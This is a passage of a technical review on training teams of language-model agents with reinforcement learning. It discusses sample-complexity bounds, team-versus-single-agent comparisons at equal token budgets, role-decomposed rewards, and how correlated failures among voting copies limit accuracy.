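When segments depend on each other, errors add up along the chain, so each of the $K$ stages must be accurate to $\varepsilon/K$. This multiplies the number of samples needed by $K^2$.

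Suppose three agents each have a third of the single agent's dimensions. If their segments are independent, they need a third as many samples as the single agent. With dependent segments, the bound is nine times the single agent's, and the two bounds are equal only if each of the three agents has $d/27$ dimensions. The saving in the independent case comes from making the agents smaller, so if all three are as large as the single agent, the bound is the same as for one.

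Sharing weights reduces the sum, because weights that several agents use count only once. For three full-size agents with dependent segments, the sum falls from $3d$ to $d$, and the bound falls from 27 times the single agent's to 9 times, because the factor $K^2$ remains. Su and Wu write that sharing also lowers the bound for independent segments, but that bound depends only on the size of the largest agent, which sharing does not change.

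The analysis also covers tasks that are not truly independent but are rewarded as if they were. If those rewards can differ from the true reward by up to $\alpha$, then $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon - 2\alpha$ in the bound. For a target of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a mismatch of 0.05 quadruples the number of samples needed, and at a mismatch of 0.1 or more the guarantee no longer holds.

These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not prove that an arrangement learns faster. They also assume that training finds the best policy for its data, which leaves out gradient interference. They measure the distance to the best policy the arrangement can express. In the XOR game, a shared policy needs few samples to come close to its best, which is only ½.

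Su and Wu tested the predictions on a set of school maths problems, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. In the independent version, two agents each solved one of two unrelated problems, and they learned faster than a single agent that solved both. In the dependent version, one agent wrote the reasoning and the other wrote the answer, and they learned more slowly than a single agent that wrote both. The agents had separate weights, so the claims about sharing remain untested. Both agents did the same job in the independent version, so a shared policy, which would learn from both problems, might well have done even better.

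### A team against one agent with the same budget

A team usually writes more text than one agent, so a fair comparison must let the single agent write more as well. The table shows how Zeng and colleagues did this on maths. The first three rows are for the model trained alone.

| System | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Tokens per problem at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, at most 5,120 tokens | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 | 2,900 |
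| One response, at most 15,360 tokens | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 | 3,600 |
| Most common answer of three responses | 36.9 | 57.8 | 74.0 | 8,800 |
| Revision loop, one adapter | 29.5 | 50.5 | 65.8 | 4,800 |
| Revision loop, one adapter per role | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 | 7,600 |

At the largest size, one long response did as well as the best team while using less than half as many tokens. The revision loop's advantage came largely from being able to write more. Its evaluator learned to send back solutions that had hit the length limit, and at the two larger sizes a fixed rule that did the same was about as accurate. The loop with separate adapters clearly beat both single-agent alternatives only at the smallest size.

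For voting and plan-and-work, the last column of the earlier table is even less favourable to team training, since copies of a model trained only to work alone matched or beat the trained teams at every size. Role prompts were enough to make these copies work together. On maths, only the revision loop with separate adapters beat such copies, because its generator and evaluator had learned to respond to each other.

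Training a team on shared weights can still improve results if the roles have different rewards. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained one model to play two roles, a searcher that gathers evidence and a generator that writes the answer. The searcher earns a reward when its evidence is sufficient and the generator chooses to answer. The generator earns a reward for a correct answer, or for abstaining when the evidence is insufficient. Neither role is penalized for the other's mistakes. On seven question-answering benchmarks, an 8-billion-weight model trained this way gave exactly correct answers 47.2% of the time on average, against 45.6% for the strongest single agent. Three earlier methods for training teams scored 45.6%, 37.8% and 21.4%, so dividing a task into roles does not guarantee an improvement over a single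 agent.

### Copies that fail on the same problems

In the tasks with small networks, copies had to act differently to avoid collisions or cover more ground. Voters need to differ because three copies are useful only if one succeeds where another fails. Data from Zeng and colleagues show how often this happens with untrained voters. The last column gives the chance that at least one of three voters would succeed if their failures were independent, for example $1 - 0.53^3 = 85\%$.

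| Model size (weights) | One voter is right | At least one of three is right | If failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10% | 20% | 27% |
| 1.7 billion | 27% | 44% | 61% |
| 4 billion | 47% | 64% | 85% |

The copies' results overlap because the same problems are hard for all of them, not because they write the same solutions. In trained voting teams on maths, voters disagreed 1.04 times as often as they would if each had an independent chance of solving each problem, equal to the model's usual success rate on it. Sampling therefore makes the copies about as different as it can, but it can't give them different strengths.

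A team of different models could raise this ceiling to the extent that its members find different problems hard. If two models each solve 47% of the problems, the pair covers 47% when they solve the same ones and 72% when their successes are unrelated. A pair whose strengths partly overlap would fall between these figures, and a much weaker partner would add less. Every team in this experiment used a single model, so the results show the limit for copies but not how much a mixed team would gain.

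Covering more problems also helps only if the team recognises the right answer. On 24 problems, one voter in the trained voting team with 4 billion weights and separate adapters was right while the other two agreed on a wrong answer. The aggregator chose the correct answer on only five. If one voter were a different model and it alone solved a problem, it would often be outvoted too, unless the aggregator could check the solutions instead of counting them.
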